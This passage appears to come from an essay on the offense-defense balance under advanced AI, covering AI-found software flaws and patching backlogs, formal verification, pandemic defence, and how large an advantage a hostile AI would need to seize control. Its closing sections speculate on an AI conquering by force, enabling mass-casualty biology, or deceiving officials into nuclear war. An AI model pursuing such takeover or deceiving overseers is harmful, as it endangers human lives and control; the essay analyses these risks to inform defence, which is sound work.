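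So far AI has helped people find flaws more than it has helped them attack, as Poireault (2026) also concludes in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is also measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

The 1.4% is weaker evidence about what an AI could do. Investigators can only count attacks that somebody noticed. Criminals may also have little use for new flaws while so many organisations haven't fixed the old ones. An AI trying to do as much damage as possible might use far more new flaws.

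The same figure shows that defenders don't have to fix everything at once. If they could predict which flaws attackers would use, they would have about 1,400 urgent repairs instead of 100,000. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, therefore recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation and what the affected system does, not by severity scores alone.

Fixing security flaws is now the slowest part of dealing with them for many software projects. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos model to search for flaws. The company keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing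 Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that since September total findings had grown by almost 12,000 and fixes by 15.

The figure of 217 is too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws with a fix published by maintainers, out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include fixes from maintainers who never answered the report. It also notes that repairs companies make quietly in their own products don't appear, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Still, 12% is far below the half that defenders need in the example before better tools start to help them. The share should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, unless new ones arrive faster.

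Anthropic says human review limits how quickly it can report software flaws, and it has sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to take them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. An attacker also gets false leads but can ignore the rest once one lead works, while a maintainer has to read every report.

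Different searchers also seem to be finding the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and VulnCheck thinks this is because others find and fix a flaw while the report is pending. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap favours defenders, but it also means that an attacker with similar tools may find a reported flaw before it is fixed.

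How quickly flaws get repaired depends heavily on organisation. Before June, Microsoft released fixes for about 100 flaws a month. In October it released fixes for more than 1,400, because it controls its own code and can pay people to repair it. Many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers. Researchers at the technology company Cisco expect the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would happen if the total number of flaws were roughly constant. Volunteers may not have caught up by then.

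The PHP emergency of October 2026 tested the whole process at once. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October its developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

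By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no wave of attacks on real sites. Defenders had found the flaws first, and some closed their sites until they had installed the fix. But publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. One working attack can then threaten every site that hasn't been updated. Five days without a disaster is encouraging, but a single flaw in most of the world's websites is the kind of weakness that could let an attacker succeed everywhere at once.

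### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Defenders can avoid some of this race by proving that a program has no flaws of a particular kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. A computer can check these proofs. Such work used to be slow, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

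A proof rules out every flaw of the kind it covers, including those nobody has found, whereas a search removes flaws one at a time. If software is proven to have no memory errors, attackers can't exploit one, however many they are and even if they are superintelligent. Attackers also gain much less from proofs than defenders do, although a failed proof can lead them to a flaw. Claude had to repair some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them.

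The proofs are narrow. One shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error, but it covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. An attacker can still attack the hardware, steal a password or deceive an employee. A proof that a program follows a cipher exactly doesn't help if the cipher is weak, as some of the ciphers that AI examined in 2026 were. And 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software. But if AI keeps making proofs easier to produce, they are probably the defenders' best chance of a lasting advantage, because they don't depend on having a better AI than the attacker.

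### Why biology is harder to defend

Biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches millions of computers overnight. Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied the asymmetries in biology in 2025, and Chan and colleagues describe the most important one: AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to make vaccines and give them to patients one by one.

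At 40 million doses a day, roughly the fastest the world managed in 2021, giving 8 billion people a single dose would take 200 days. Before that would come months of testing, which made up most of Moderna's timetable. An outbreak that doubled every five days would grow from one case to 8 billion in 165 days if nothing slowed it. Real outbreaks slow down, but the comparison shows why instant vaccine design wouldn't be enough.

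A better AI may not give defenders much of an advantage either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for something harmful that a somewhat weaker model helped create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and adds that AI may widen that advantage.

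Defenders can stop an outbreak without covering every weakness. Like the nuclear chain reaction in Yudkowsky's example, an outbreak grows only while each case leads to more than one new case on average. If the average is three, defenders need to prevent only a little over two-thirds of infections. Two independent measures that each halve transmission would bring the average down to 0.75, and the outbreak would shrink.

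Early detection makes an outbreak much easier to stop. If cases double every five days, a response that starts 25 days sooner faces one thirty-second as many. In 2003 health authorities stopped SARS after it had reached more than two dozen countries. They had no vaccine and relied mainly on isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The same approach failed to stop COVID-19, so it can't be the only defence.

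Good masks and clean indoor air work even if nobody has identified the disease, so governments can prepare them years in advance. A reusable mask for every essential worker would be fairly cheap. If 5% of the world's population needed one and each cost $30, the total would be about $12 billion. Such a stockpile could keep electricity, food and hospitals going while people made a vaccine, though it wouldn't end an outbreak.

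An attacker would also have slow physical work to do, and would have no safe way to find out in advance how an outbreak would develop. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes Amodei, who thinks attack has the advantage in biology but that future technology could shift the balance towards defence. That seems possible, but most of the protection has to exist before the attack, and governments would need years to build it even though AI could help design it in days.

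### How large an advantage would an attacker need?

An attacker can do serious harm through software without any advantage over humanity, since criminals already break into badly run organisations with ordinary tools. Against a company that fixes its flaws quickly, a lead of a few months in AI might be enough, because the attacker could find flaws that the company's own tools still missed. That lead would help much less if rival AI systems were helping to defend the company. If a system had been thoroughly proven free of certain kinds of flaw, no lead would help the attacker find one of those, and the attacker would have to target people or hardware instead.

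To damage power stations or factories through their computers, an attacker has to know how each type of plant works and get past staff who can switch to manual control. An AI could learn much of what it needed to know about the plants from manuals and stolen files, then reuse that knowledge wherever the equipment was the same. A skilled team might be enough to black out one region, but keeping many countries without power for months would require a large advantage over all the people trying to restore it.

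An old military rule of thumb is that attackers need about three times the defenders' strength at the point where they try to break through. Surprise can provide that advantage in one place, as it did when the Allies landed in Normandy. An AI that wanted to conquer the world by force would need the same advantage repeatedly, against opponents who knew after the first attack that they were at war.

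Biology is probably the field where endangering a given number of lives takes the smallest advantage. An AI could be dangerous there without being superhuman, if it gave a small group abilities that only specialists have today. Millions of deaths are therefore possible at a much lower level of capability than a takeover would require. Ending civilisation would be considerably harder. A pandemic in the 14th century killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and European society survived. That precedent is only partly reassuring because modern cities depend more on distant supplies, but an attacker would still have to overcome isolation, stockpiles and emergency measures almost everywhere.

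Nuclear weapons are the closest thing that exists to a means of destroying civilisation. A commenter on O'Keefe's essay pointed out that the defence so far has been to convince people not to use them. An AI wouldn't have to invent anything or outproduce anyone to cause a nuclear war. As O'Keefe replied, the danger depends on whether people can keep it from seizing control of the weapons. It might not need control if it could deceive the officials who have it, so the advantage it would need depends largely on how carefully they check a warning of attack before acting.
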